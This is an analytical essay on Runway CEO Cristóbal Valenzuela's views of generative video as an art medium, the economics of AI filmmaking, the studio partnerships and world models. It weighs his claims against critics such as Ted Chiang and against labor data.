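# Cristóbal Valenzuela of Runway on AI as a creative medium, world models, copyright and regulation

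## Valenzuela's background and his case for AI as an artistic medium

Cristóbal Valenzuela is a Chilean-born software developer who founded Runway, a New York company, with two classmates in 2018 and has led it since. He came to this work from economics and design. Runway makes generative video models, which are neural networks trained on many videos to produce new footage from a prompt, which can be text, an image or existing video. Valenzuela's central claim is that AI is a new artistic medium with its own techniques and art forms, just as photography is distinct from painting.

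### From Santiago to Runway

Valenzuela grew up in Santiago and made home videos as a teenager. According to *Cristóbal Valenzuela*, a biographical page from New York University's Tisch School of the Arts, he took a degree in economics and business management at Adolfo Ibáñez University, paying his way by building websites and shooting promotional videos, and pursued a master's in arts and design in 2012. He then taught design at Adolfo Ibáñez.

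In 2012 a museum in Chile showed Valenzuela's installation "Regression". He had connected his grandfather's typewriter to his own software, so that when visitors typed, videos appeared on the surrounding white walls as the words were printed on an endless sheet of paper. He described the piece to VentureBeat in the summer of 2023, and the interviewer took it as proof that he had been thinking about text-to-video for a decade. That reading is generous, because although the installation responded to typed words with video, it only played clips that already existed.

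Valenzuela left Chile because of neural style transfer, a technique that redraws one image in the style of another. He told Lengyel in a 2020 interview, *We shape our tools and thereafter our tools shape us*, that he quit his job to study "computational creativity" full time after coming across Gene Kogan's work with the technique. In 2016 he moved to New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program (ITP), which has a reputation as an art school for engineers. Research groups were then publishing models that could caption a photograph or repaint a street, but artists had to do a lot of technical setup before they could try one. Valenzuela compared this to grinding pigments by hand for weeks before painting anything.

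Valenzuela tried to remove that barrier with his thesis. In his thesis description, *Runway*, he proposed a desktop application that would let artists and designers run already trained models. The plan did not include training new ones. About 200 people tested an early version in 2018. The name is a pun on the runway as a platform for models.

He founded the company that year with Anastasis Germanidis and Alejandro Matamala Ortiz, whom he had met at ITP. Robison (2024), in *As OpenAI targets Hollywood with Sora, Runway’s CEO is waiting*, describes the three as immigrants with backgrounds in film, computer science, design and econometrics. Valenzuela told her about anti-poetry, a literary revolt against traditional forms, to explain the company's taste for breaking conventions.

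Valenzuela was sole chief executive until February 26, 2026, when Runway announced in *New Leaders to Support Our Next Phase of Growth* (2026) that Germanidis would become co-CEO. Germanidis had led the research, and the company said the title formalized an existing structure. The two still shared the post in late August, when Journal du Net's *Anastasis Germanidis (Runway)* (2026) described Germanidis as co-CEO.

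### How a prompt becomes a clip

Most generative video models work by diffusion, a method that starts from random noise and removes it in stages. To train a network to recognize noise, engineers compress a clip from the training data into a smaller grid of numbers z and mix in random noise ε. They give the network the noisy version, a·z + b·ε, where a and b set the proportions, together with a caption of the clip. The network estimates ε, and the engineers adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the true noise. They repeat this over a very large number of clips.

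After training, the network can work on noise that has no clip underneath it. Running the trained model to produce an output is called inference.

1. An encoder turns the prompt into numbers that represent its content.
2. The computer fills a grid the size of the whole compressed clip (height, width and time) with random noise.
3. The network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without. The gap between the estimates indicates what the prompt contributes, and the software exaggerates it so that the result follows the prompt more closely.
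4. The software subtracts some of the estimated noise and returns to step 3, often for dozens of rounds.
5. A decoder expands the cleaned grid into full-size frames.

The network processes all the frames together, which helps a coat stay the same color throughout. The DeepLearning.AI article *Coherent, Interactive Worlds* contrasts this with GWM-1, a later Runway model that generates frames one after another so that a user can intervene as the scene runs.

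Two properties of the procedure matter to the argument about art. Each clip starts from new random noise, so one prompt can produce any number of different results. A prompt also leaves most of the picture open. For example, "A woman walks down a wet street" does not specify her face, the buildings or the light, so the network fills them in using patterns from its training data.

In December 2017, Valenzuela and Germanidis released Uncanny Road, a tool for drawing an endless street with generative adversarial networks, an older technique in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. One of the two research methods behind the tool worked at 256 by 256 pixels, and image models at the time often blurred detail. Runway's early product did as much analysis as generation. NYU Tisch's *ITP Alum Profiled in The Verge* (2019) describes how an animator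 could use it to extract a wireframe figure from footage of an actor. In 2019 an editor could also use it to isolate a stray coffee cup in a shot.

In 2022 Runway worked with researchers at LMU Munich on Stable Diffusion, which makes still images from text. Gen-1, which restyled existing footage, followed in February 2023. Runway (2025) calls it the first publicly available video generation model. A few months later came Gen-2, which made clips from text or images. Before Gen-4 in March 2025, characters and places tended to change between shots, which made longer stories hard to tell. Gen-4 can use one reference image to keep a character consistent across scenes and lighting, and it makes clips of five or ten seconds at 720p, according to ETCentric's *Runway Gen-4 Tackles AI’s Elusive Video Scene Consistency*.

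Aleph, which Runway (2025) introduced that July, edits existing footage. It can remove an object, change the lighting or show the scene from another angle. A second version, in May 2026, extended this to 30 seconds at 1080p.

### The argument of the two essays

Before comparing AI to the camera, Valenzuela compared it to the collapsible paint tube, which the American painter John Goffe Rand introduced in 1841. He made the comparison in *Machine Learning En Plein Air*, an essay from around the time of his thesis that Runway keeps on its website. Before the tube, painters ground their own pigments and stored them in pigs' bladders. The tube let them carry paint outdoors, and Impressionism followed. This history is a little too neat, since John Constable, whom Valenzuela lists among the outdoor painters, died four years before Rand's invention. But the comparison is about access, because the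 tube changed who could paint and where, while the result was still painting.

The camera makes a larger claim, and Valenzuela made it his main comparison once Runway had its own video models to sell. He set out the argument in two short essays, *Art is about asking questions* (April 2024) and *A New Media Landscape* (October 2024). He posted the October essay on X as well, where PetaPixel's *Runway CEO Compares AI to the Invention of Photography* (2024) picked it up. Together with his interviews they give three premises:

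- New tools have created new art forms. The camera led to photography and later to cinema, television and TikTok.
- AI resembles the camera more than it resembles a better paintbrush. Current models correspond to daguerreotypes, the earliest widely used photographs.
- Art is exploration. It has no right answer that a machine could return when someone types in a request.

Valenzuela concludes from the history of the camera that AI "requires a new sort of artist", just as photography "wasn't a better version" of oil painting. He made this argument in a Washington Post profile, which NYU Tisch's *ITP Alum Cristóbal Valenzuela, CEO of Runway, Featured in Post Next 50* (2026) reprints. He also concludes from his account of art that AI does not replace artists, because a model is only a means of asking their questions. Either argument could fail without weakening the other.

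The historical argument relies on an example chosen from technologies that succeeded as artistic media. Ted Chiang, the American science fiction writer, points out in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025) that enthusiasts in the 1980s and 1990s expected hypertext, with its branching links, to transform fiction, but interactive fiction remained a relatively small genre. So a new technical capacity does not guarantee an important art form. Nor can anyone check the prediction soon. More than half a century passed between the daguerreotype of 1839 and the first film screenings of the 1890s.

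Valenzuela seems comfortable with that uncertainty. At a July 2024 conference, he recalled that people once called photographs "mirrors with memories" because they lacked a better term, and he urged artists to pursue things that do not yet have names (Fortune, 2024). Chiang agrees that nobody can plan such a form in advance, just as no one predicted the electric guitar.

The argument about exploration has a different gap. Valenzuela describes art as "a novelty search", which is also the name of a computer method that rewards a program for finding behavior unlike anything it has found before. Since machines can search for novelty, the lack of a right answer would not stop them from making art if art were only that. He also needs the premise that the search must be somebody's. He came close to stating it in 2023, when he told VentureBeat that anyone can be an artist by using something "to express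 a view of the world". That premise fills the gap and brings his position closer to that of his critics than the essays suggest.

### Tool, camera, medium, infrastructure

In the two essays, Valenzuela calls AI a storytelling tool, a new kind of camera, an expressive medium, and infrastructure as basic as electricity. These descriptions are compatible if they apply to different layers. The trained model would be infrastructure, the product built on it would be a tool with the historical role of a camera, and the practice that develops around the product would be a medium.

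Calling AI a tool, a medium or infrastructure has different implications for artists. A tool serves a purpose its user already has, so an editor who erases a coffee cup with Runway is still an editor. A medium gives people purposes they did not have before. Infrastructure does not set artists apart, because they all use it, as every film director uses electricity. Valenzuela argues in the October essay that "AI company" has become a meaningless label because every company will use AI. By the same reasoning, "AI artist" should become meaningless too, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI requires a new sort of artist. He could answer that the new artists will take their name from art forms that do not exist yet, as photographers took theirs from photography rather than chemistry.

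Runway's engineering leans toward treating AI as a tool rather than a new medium. If early generated video had a style of its own, it was metamorphosis; Robison noted that shape-shifting creatures figured prominently in the films at Runway's AI festival. A company intent on a new medium might have developed that style, but Runway treated the instability as a defect. It advertises Gen-4 for its consistency and for effects that can sit beside live action and animation. This control makes business sense and gives artists more to work with, but it also brings the output closer to familiar cinema.

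The two essays also differ on who makes the work. In the April essay, Valenzuela describes AI as an instrument used by an artist who asks questions. In the October essay, he imagines a show that generates itself while someone watches, responds to the viewer and "creates for you". The viewer of such a show has not asked for anything in particular. An artist could still design the show's world and its rules, as a game designer does. Valenzuela's mention of "world building" hints at this role, but he does not say who would fill it or what they would decide.

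Runway has since changed how it describes itself again. In October 2024 Valenzuela wrote that Runway was a media and entertainment company and that it was a mistake to see AI as the end goal. By October 2026 the company's home page, *Building Real-World Intelligence*, presented creative software as one of three platforms on the same models, alongside robotics and developer services. The shift toward simulating the physical world makes art one of several uses of the infrastructure, but it does not refute the case for AI as an artistic medium, since film stock has also served both science and art.

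### Chiang's objection and a hard case

Chiang made the case against AI as an artistic medium in an August 2024 New Yorker essay, "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art". He argued that art consists of a great many choices, and that someone who writes a prompt makes very few. In the interview with Erickson, he said that art concentrates intention, while generative AI dilutes it by turning small inputs into big outputs. In more technical terms, he argued that a good interface offers as many degrees of freedom as the thing it controls, which is why a pilot's yoke moves in more ways than a steering wheel, and that its effects are predictable once the user has practiced. Photoshop passes this test, but in Chiang's view a short text prompt does not, because an image can vary in far more ways than a sentence can specify.

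Valenzuela answered the same charge a year before Chiang's essay appeared. His example was "Genesis", a 45-second science fiction trailer that Nicolas Neubert made with Gen-2 and that drew millions of views in 2023. Valenzuela told VentureBeat that the maker of such a film generates many versions, picks one, builds on it and assembles a story from the results, though people assume it comes from typing a line. He said that owning a canvas and paint does not make someone an artist either, and that "you need to paint a lot."

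Take two users, then. One types a sentence and keeps the first clip. The other generates hundreds of versions and edits them.

Valenzuela and Chiang largely agree about the person who types a sentence and keeps the first clip. Valenzuela rejects the idea of art as an input-output mechanism, which describes this case. His remark that anyone can be an artist might allow the clip to count as art if the sentence expressed a view of the world, but it would count because of the sentence.

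Picking from hundreds of versions gives the user little control over what is inside the frame. Choosing one clip out of 256 conveys as much information as answering eight yes-or-no questions. A ten-second clip at 720p and 24 frames a second has about 220 million pixels, and although neighboring pixels mostly repeat each other, the model still decides nearly all of it. Repeated rounds of selection add control slowly, and each new batch can surprise the user. Someone who only selects is acting as a curator, which can take judgment and taste.

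Editing gives the user more control. With Aleph, a user can alter an object or the lighting and leave the rest of the shot unchanged. With the 2026 version, the user can rework a single frame in detail, and the model carries the change through the shot. Runway's *Introducing Aleph 2.0 and Edit Studio* (2026) recommends this approach on the grounds that other video models "leave the final look up to the model", so users do not know what they will get. Chiang had made the same complaint about prompts a year earlier. Editing a frame addresses much of that complaint, because the user can change the frame as freely as in an ordinary image editor and see the look before generating the video. The model still largely determines movement and anything the frame does not show.

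Counting choices has weaknesses as a test of art. Tim Boucher, an artist who works with AI, replied to Chiang that a prompt for a picture involves decisions about expression, weather, vantage point and lens, and that he is hardly aware of choosing at all when his own writing or painting goes well. The first point is a fair correction, but the second is weaker because a skilled artist can make choices without consciously thinking about them. A harder example for Chiang is *Fountain*, a factory-made urinal that Marcel Duchamp submitted to an exhibition in 1917. It involved few choices, and museums treat it as a landmark. Chiang can account for it because he also holds that the value of art depends on the context in which someone made it. But if context can make up for a small number of choices, that number alone doesn't rule a work out as art.

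Chiang's argument also fits prose better than film. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, 2025), he observes that writing needs little more than pencil and paper, whereas a filmmaker's budget determines what they can do. A director who could never afford to film a flooded city may gain choices from a video model, even while giving up control over each wave. Chiang does not draw that conclusion, and he maintains that existing generative programs fail his test for a good interface. It is still the strongest argument available to Valenzuela, because it implies that the editing user has more to decide than before.

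### A camera that composes

A photographer composes a picture by choosing where to stand, what to leave out and when to press the shutter, and the camera records the light. Runway says that Gen-4 users provide reference images and describe the composition, and the model "will do the rest". The model therefore supplies most of what a photographer would have found by looking.

Valenzuela has a partial defense, since he says in the October essay that he means the camera's historical impact, not the literal capture of images. The comparison is reasonable as a claim about history, because a machine can give rise to new forms and industries whether or not it composes. We don't yet know whether AI will do so, as he predicts.

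The comparison with photography helps Valenzuela less on the question of replacement. Photography made room for a new kind of artist partly because the camera left composition to a person. If a video model also composes the image, the precedent no longer shows that a new kind of artist must appear. Someone who types one sentence is more like a client commissioning a picture than a photographer taking one. Film directors also delegate much of the composition, but to a cinematographer, who has intentions of their own and can be asked about them.

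The comparison works better when the user makes more of the decisions. Someone who supplies the reference images, sets the look of a frame and cuts the results together is composing, though the work is closer to collage and film editing than to photography. The camera may therefore be a limiting metaphor, like those Valenzuela criticized in the 2020 interview with Lengyel. He complained that creative software had relied for decades on metaphors from older objects, such as the pencil and the scissors, and that these limited what people thought their tools could do.

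## Filmmaking, jobs and the falling cost of video

Valenzuela expects the cost of making video to fall until a producer pays for little more than computing time. He explained the economics in his July 2025 essay *It's All About The Pixel Economy*. A few weeks earlier, he had defended much of the same argument to the journalist Nilay Patel in The Verge's *Runway CEO Cris Valenzuela wants Hollywood to embrace AI video*.

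### The pixel economy

Filmmakers today pay for crews, sets, equipment, specialist software and people who know how to use it. Valenzuela argues that a generative video model does part of that work through inference, so the cost of an image falls toward the cost of computing it. Once anyone can make a polished image, that skill is no longer scarce, and he expects value to move to ideas and to distribution, the means of reaching an audience. He also expects people to make far more video than they do now, eventually generating about as many seconds as they watch.

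Cheaper chips reduce only the cost of making the images. People must still be paid to write the script, choose between takes, clear the rights and market the result. Valenzuela told The Verge that Runway could take a film costing hundreds of millions of dollars and help a studio make it for "a couple of million". Cutting a budget from $200 million to $2 million would require a model to replace 99% of the spending, which is hard to believe of any production with well-known actors.

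The claim about seconds generated and watched is easier to judge with numbers.

| Case | Minutes generated | Minutes watched | Generated per minute watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ten-minute video, a million viewers | 10 | 10 million | 0.000001 |
| The same video, with 50 takes generated for each one kept | 500 | about 10 million | 0.00005 |
| A million people each generate ten minutes and watch it once | 10 million | 10 million | 1 |

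The last column is one divided by the average number of views per generated minute, so it reaches 1 only if that average falls to one. If people spent half their viewing time on popular films and half on footage made for them alone, the figure would be about one half. Valenzuela is therefore in effect predicting that people will mostly watch video that no one else sees. Cheaper production of ordinary films would barely change the figure, even if a great deal of footage were wasted.

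Generating video for a single viewer is also expensive, because the cost isn't shared. Suppose inference costs five cents a second. Ten minutes of video then costs $30, or 0.003 cents per viewer if a million people watch it. If each of the million generates their own ten minutes, the total is $30 million. Ten minutes of a 100-minute film with a $200 million budget costs $20 million, so the film would be cheaper at that inference price. For a personal ten minutes to cost one cent, the price of inference would have to fall 3,000-fold. Interactive worlds, which a model generates afresh for each user, are the most likely way to reach Valenzuela's figure.

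### What Runway can charge for

If making pixels costs almost nothing, a company that sells them has trouble charging much for them. Valenzuela told Patel that Runway can charge for "whatever delta I'm helping you improve", meaning a share of what the customer saves. A monopolist could keep most of that saving, but Runway competes with Google, OpenAI, ByteDance and others, and a studio can choose whichever supplier asks for the smallest share. This competition pushes the price toward the cost of inference, and the studio or its audience keeps the rest of the saving.

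Valenzuela had seen this happen to an earlier product. In Gleeson's *Cristóbal Valenzuela, CEO of Runway, on rethinking the primitives of video*, he called video editing a commodity that anyone could package and sell, and said Runway's protection was speed. He gave a similar answer about models in 2025, saying he preferred to spend on new capabilities because engineers soon make the older ones cheap. With that strategy, Runway earns a premium only while it stays ahead, and the research is expensive. The company was not profitable when he spoke to Patel.

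By late 2026 Runway was also selling access to its competitors' models. Over four days that November it added image models from Minimax, Ideogram and Kling to its paid plans, according to Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog*. The customer buys one subscription and one workspace. In the same week Runway extended a feature that publishes advertisements directly to Google's ad campaigns and tracks how they perform. This is distribution, where Valenzuela says the value is going, so Runway's product decisions fit his theory fairly well.

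The essay also forecasts that about half of major public software companies will not survive the five years to mid-2030. Cheap generation threatens companies whose pricing depends on their software being hard to replace. But incumbents can add the new technology to products people already have. Patel told Valenzuela that the usage rate of generative AI in Adobe's products was "basically 100%". If value moves to distribution, companies that already have customers start with an advantage, which counts against the forecast.

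### More drafts, better films?

Valenzuela's best example of a saving is the storyboard, the sequence of drawings that shows how a scene will look before anyone films it. An artist may spend one to two weeks storyboarding a scene or two. Valenzuela described a call in which people from a studio read him part of a script while he generated pictures in Runway. He said the storyboard was finished by the time they stopped reading. This use is common. Kahn (2024) reported in *Runway CEO says Hollywood should embrace AI, not fear it* that Agbo, the directors Anthony and Joe Russo's production company, used AI mostly for storyboards and concept images.

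Patel objected that the gap between the screenwriter and the storyboard artist is "where the magic happens". An artist who draws a scene has to decide where the camera stands and what the audience sees first, and may find that the scene doesn't work. Valenzuela replied that people obsess about process, and that a screenwriter wants to get ideas out and test them quickly. He added that filmmakers now spend three or four years on a project that a studio may cancel, and that with faster tools they could try many more.

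Both can be right, depending on what the production does with the time it saves. A director and an artist who go through ten generated versions together may argue longer about the scene than they would have over one set of drawings. If the producer drops the artist because the pictures already exist, the production also loses the artist's opinion. Valenzuela's reply assumes that studios will use the savings to make more attempts.

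He also told Patel that "quantity leads to quality", citing Picasso and musicians who play every day. Picasso was prolific, though usual estimates put his paintings at around 13,500, not the "hundreds of thousands" Valenzuela mentioned. More importantly, Picasso improved by making the pictures himself, while someone who generates a hundred clips mostly gets practice in choosing among them.

Choosing from more drafts is useful, but the returns shrink as the number grows. If the quality of drafts follows a bell curve, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900 more drafts and adds less than going from 10 to 100, and someone still has to watch them all and recognize the best one.

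Valenzuela cited *Flow*, an animated film about a cat, as evidence that small teams can now match studio quality. The film won an Academy Award in 2025. He guessed correctly that it cost less than $10 million; the budget was about €3.5 million. But generative AI wasn't the reason for the low budget. The Latvian director Gints Zilbalodis and a small team animated the film in Blender, a free 3D program, over about five years. They began in 2019, before video models could make usable footage. *Flow* supports the claim that a good film can be made on a small budget, but it isn't evidence that AI closes the gap with studios, which was what Patel had asked about.

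Valenzuela was more careful about *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, the 2022 film often cited as Runway's Hollywood breakthrough. He told Semafor in *Runway CEO* (2023) that the filmmakers used Runway in only a few scenes, and that it was more important that the editing team had seven people.

### Who gets the new jobs

Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike when Valenzuela gave that interview, partly over AI. He said he empathized with them, and that photography had augmented art and created new artists instead of killing it. He told VentureBeat that the debate "needs to be more nuanced". He was defending the future of art, but the strikers were worried that studios would generate their likenesses or replace their jobs, and an art form can flourish while many of the people who practiced it lose their income.

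In a June 2025 thread on X, Valenzuela addressed the question of jobs directly, arguing that society should "protect people" and not jobs. His example was the knocker-up, who woke workers by tapping on their windows until the alarm clock made the job unnecessary. He made the same case to Patel, using elevator operators and the orchestras that accompanied silent films as examples, and conceded that "we're going to lose some jobs". As a remedy, he proposed training people to do new things with the technology.

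This requires the people who lost the old jobs to get the new ones. Cinema orchestras are a bad example of that, because about 22,000 American musicians lost theater work within a few years of the first talking pictures, while soundtrack recording created only a few hundred jobs. Valenzuela named the film composer Hans Zimmer as a product of the industry that followed, but Zimmer was born in 1957, thirty years after *The Jazz Singer*.

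Telephone operators show the same pattern in more detail. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, compares American cities that mechanized their telephone exchanges between 1920 and 1940 with cities that had not yet done so. Young women who entered the labor market after mechanization found other work, such as secretarial jobs, and their overall employment did not fall. But existing operators were less likely to be working at all ten years later, and those who were working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Valenzuela's history holds for people who start work after a job is automated, but the phrase "protect people" refers to those already doing the job.

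Film work has shrunk, though it is hard to say how much of this is due to AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that film industry employment in Los Angeles County fell from about 142,000 at the end of 2022 to about 100,000 two years later. The strikes, the end of the streaming boom and the move of productions abroad all happened in or around that period, and most of the drop came before video models were good enough for professional shots. The effects group Technicolor, which owned the studios MPC and The Mill, collapsed in February 2025. Its management blamed the slow recovery from the pandemic, a costly corporate separation and the writers' strike.

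The case for an AI effect rests more on what employers say they intend. In *Future Unscripted* (2024), a survey of 300 entertainment executives by the consultancy CVL Economics, three quarters said that generative AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their divisions. The Animation Guild and other artists' groups commissioned the survey, and executives may exaggerate their progress with a fashionable technology. In November 2026 David Ellison, who runs the studio group Skydance, outlined plans to cut annual costs by $6 billion. According to Lang (2026), in *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden*, he promised that AI would make production faster and cheaper without replacing artists. That promise is hard to keep if much of the saving is to come from production, where pay is a large part of the cost.

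Valenzuela's examples have the same difficulty. He told Masters of Scale that when a script changes after filming, a studio can use Runway to turn a daytime shot into night instead of flying the actors back for a reshoot. The actors and crew would have earned money on that reshoot. He told Patel that effects artists never get a weekend off and would welcome faster tools, which is plausible, but an employer can also use them to hire fewer artists. If a storyboard that used to take two weeks takes an hour, studios would have to commission about 80 times as many to buy the same number of working hours.

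Retraining could narrow the gap. Runway gives schools free access, and New York University's film school offers a course on using Runway. This helps people starting their careers, but a fifty-year-old storyboard artist with a mortgage needs paid time to retrain and an employer afterward. Valenzuela did not tell Patel who would provide either.

### Too much to watch

Cheaper video also means more of it. In the June 2025 thread, Valenzuela quoted an 1853 complaint about the publication of 5,500 new novels to show that people have long feared having too much content. His answer is curation. In the 2023 Semafor interview, he compared the AI filmmaker to a museum curator and said that once content costs almost nothing to create, what matters is "how you put it all together".

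The precedent is fair up to a point. At one novel a week, a reader would have needed more than a century to finish those 5,500, and readers managed with help from reviewers, libraries and friends. But that help depends on many people reading the same books, and a critic can't review a video that one person generated and watched once. The curated culture in the thread and the audience of one in the Pixel Economy essay are therefore different futures, and curators would have less to do as viewing moved toward the second.

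Runway's AI Film Festival shows curation in practice. Submissions grew from 300 in 2023 to about 3,000 in 2024, according to Quartz, and 6,000 in 2025, when the festival showed ten films. If the 2025 entries averaged five minutes, watching them all would take 500 hours. Valenzuela told the audience at that year's opening that "millions of people are making billions of videos" with AI tools, according to the Associated Press report *Film festival showcases what artificial intelligence can do on the big screen* (Grantham-Philips, 2025).

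A jury that included the directors Harmony Korine and Gaspar Noé gave the top prize to *Total Pixel Space*, a short about how many digital images could exist. Fortune (2025) reported that its maker had tried and failed to express the idea in other media. In *Curated realities*, a 2025 account of the festival, the reporter admits to being moved by the film, and Valenzuela replies that the winner would never have thought of himself as a filmmaker. This is good evidence that the tools let in people whom film had shut out. It is weaker evidence for the prediction he made to Patel, that in ten years the bar will be ideas and not connections or money, because the festival turned away 599 of every 600 films and much therefore depends on who selects them.

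However, digital cameras and computer effects also made production cheaper, and Semafor's interviewer observed that they should already have helped independent filmmakers compete with the big studios but had not. Large studios kept their advantage in marketing and distribution, where the Pixel Economy essay expects value to gather.

### A film without a camera

Valenzuela once seemed to expect that film would be completely automated. "I think we're not far from being able to completely generate a film," he said in Sacra's *What is Runway's approach to using machine learning for the programmable generation*, and he said he meant every actor, voice, sound effect and scene. The quote comes from the interview with Gleeson, which dates to late 2021 or early 2022, because he also said in it that Runway had recently turned three and would double its team by the end of 2022. In 2023 he told TIME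 that all the media people consume would eventually be AI-generated.

In 2025 Valenzuela told Patel that writers used to email him scripts and ask him to make the movie, thinking a prompt would return a finished film. "It will probably never work like that," he said. When Masters of Scale asked him much the same thing a few months later, he answered "kind of-ish", depending on how well the person knows the tool.

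The early statement and the 2025 one do not conflict, because the first was about how a film's material is made and the second was about who makes the decisions. A director could generate every shot and sound in a film and still make thousands of decisions about them, just as animators have long made films without photographing anything. "Probably never" fits less well with Valenzuela's October 2024 essay, in which he imagined a show that generates itself for the person watching. A model that can do that can presumably also turn a script into some kind of film, though perhaps not the one the writer intended.

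The early forecast has since come true. According to WireByte's *AI-Generated Films Debut, Shifting Focus to Audience Engagement* (2026), a 90-minute AI-generated film called *Hell Grind* took two weeks to make. It is less clear whether people want to watch such films. In *Crossing the Uncanny Valley of AI Media*, Runway describes showing three fully generated shorts and a mock advertisement to producers, actors, guild members and others, and says it sees the first signs that viewers respond to the story and not the technology. Ticket sales would be better evidence, since Runway chose the films and reported the reactions itself.

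### The studio deals

Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick* and *The Hunger Games*, became the first major studio to sign with an AI video company when it announced a partnership with Runway in September 2024. Meyer (2024) reported in Fortune that Runway would use the studio's catalog. Runway planned to fine-tune its existing models, which means training them further on a smaller, specialized collection. Only Lionsgate would have access to the result, which it would use for storyboards before filming and for editing and effects afterward. An executive said it could save "millions and millions of dollars", according to *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation*.

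Expectations then far exceeded what the technology could do. In August 2025 Lionsgate's vice chairman, Michael Burns, told New York magazine's Vulture that he could ask for an anime version of one of the studio's action franchises, and "Three hours later, I'll have the movie." Valenzuela had told Patel that such a request would probably never work. A month later, TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate’s Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?* cited unnamed sources who said that Lionsgate's catalog was too small to support such projects, and that even Disney's would be too small. Lawyers also had to consider whether actors and others held rights in the films. Lionsgate replied that its AI work was going ahead as planned on several fronts and that the deal was not exclusive.

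The sources' complaint that the library is too small is plausible for a model trained from scratch. Lionsgate owns about 20,000 titles. Even at five hours a title, that is 100,000 hours of footage. YouTube says its users upload 500 hours of video a minute, which means they upload that much in under four hours. Fine-tuning needs far less footage, because the model has already learned how people and objects move. A studio's library could plausibly teach the model a visual style, but it could not add abilities the model lacked, such as keeping a performance consistent for ninety minutes.

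The partnership grew anyway, with more modest aims. Runway (2026) announced in June that Lionsgate had taken an equity stake in the company and that the two would develop new projects together, starting with a series of short episodes based on existing Lionsgate properties. The announcement does not mention the custom model, a finished film or any savings. Broadcast's *Short-form series in works that will tap US studio’s IP* reported that Lionsgate paid Runway no cash for its stake, and TheWrap's *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts* noted that the companies gave no release date.

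Valenzuela said in the announcement that the studios most serious about AI see it as "a creative resource, not a cost-cutting tool". That is a change of emphasis from a year earlier, when he told Patel that Runway could charge for the money it saves.

Investors do not seem convinced that Lionsgate has gained much. *Lionsgate pushed to sell as market prices it as an AI loser* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anson Funds, an activist investor, told the board in July 2026 that the studio's shares fall sharply when a new AI video model appears. Anson wants Lionsgate to redefine itself or sell, so it has reason to stress the problem. It also believes that Lionsgate could license its library at a premium. On that view, familiar characters are the scarce asset. This fits Valenzuela's theory that value moves away from production, but it favors established studios over newcomers with good ideas.

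Runway's other partnerships are narrower or less well documented. AMC Networks, the cable company behind *The Walking Dead*, agreed in June 2025 to use Runway to make marketing images and visualize shows before production. Valenzuela called the moment "make-or-break" for entertainment companies. According to *Curated realities*, Runway trains models on some partners' data and embeds staff with others to build tools around the way they already work.

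The Ankler's *‘What’s Ethical AI?’* also lists deals with Netflix and Disney, though Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Netflix was already using the software in production while Disney was still testing it. A Netflix employee, Girish Balakrishnan, later joined a Runway discussion of AI in working productions, which gen-ai.news' *Netflix & FutureCel on AI, Craft and What Gets Made* (2026) summarized as being more about creative decisions than technology. Through its partnership with Runway, IMAX showed the ten festival films in ten American cities in August 2025, giving them access to an audience, which cheaper video generation does not provide.

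## World models and the simulation of the physical world

The self-generating show that Valenzuela imagined in October 2024 would need a model that can determine what happens next, whatever the viewer does. World models do this by predicting how a scene will change, including in response to actions taken in it. World models have since become Runway's main research goal, and Valenzuela expects them to matter in robotics as well as entertainment.

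### What a world model predicts

A world model estimates p(next state | state, action), the probability of each possible next state given the current state and an action. A video generator estimates p(frames | prompt). It makes a whole clip from a description, and nobody can intervene partway through. A language model estimates p(next word | previous words).

Suppose a robot is pushing a cup toward the edge of a table. The cup's center is 5 cm from the edge, and the cup falls if its center passes the edge. On average, the cup slides as far as the robot pushes it, but friction varies, so the distance has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. A good world model would predict that the cup almost never falls after a 3 cm push, falls about 16% of the time after a 4.5 cm push, and about 98% of the time after a 6 cm push. The robot can compare these predictions before it moves. A video generator given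 the prompt "a robot pushes a cup" might produce a convincing fall, but the robot couldn't use the clip to work out how far it can safely push.

Long simulations are hard because each prediction becomes part of the input to the next. At 24 frames a second, a minute needs 1,440 predictions. If each independently had a 0.999 probability of staying consistent, the whole minute would stay consistent with probability 0.999^1440, or about 24%. Raising that to 90% would require a failure rate of about one frame in 14,000. These figures are only illustrative, since real errors are not independent. A slightly deformed cup in one frame makes the next harder to get right. But engineers can train a network on its own flawed output so that it learns to recover. According to Runway's *Research Papers*, the company did this for Solaris, a model that generates working software interfaces frame by frame.

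### Minds and worlds

Runway announced its world model research in December 2023. In *Introducing General World Models*, Germanidis (2023) wrote that earlier world models covered a single video game or a narrow task such as driving, while a general world model would cover a wide range of situations. He described Gen-2 as a very early and limited example. This uses the term loosely, because users could not act inside a Gen-2 clip. He also listed what was missing: consistent maps of an environment, the ability to move and act in it, and realistic models of human behavior.

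By mid-2025 Valenzuela was using this research program to criticize other AI companies. He told Garfinkle (2025), in *Runway’s AI transformed films*, that AI labs had been "very obsessed with simulating the human mind" and that this might be the wrong approach in the long term. He wanted to simulate "how the world works". A Financial Times interview that year, which OODA Loop's *Runway’s Cristóbal Valenzuela* partly reproduces, presents world models as a step away from both chatbots and video generation tools. In April 2026 he went further on TechCrunch's podcast, saying that learning from video is a purer path to general intelligence than learning from language alone, according to a summary of Equity's *Is AI video just a prequel?* (2026).

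Runway set out the reasoning in *Universal World Simulator* (2025), and it has three premises:

- Text contains only what people already know, whereas video records the world directly.
- To predict the next frame, a model has to learn how objects move and how actions cause effects.
- The hardest problems, such as robotics, medicine, climate, materials and energy, are physical.

The company concludes that language models will not solve these problems and that world simulators might. In its first premise, the company underestimates text. Newton's second law fits in a short sentence and covers cases no one has ever filmed, because people have already removed the irrelevant details.

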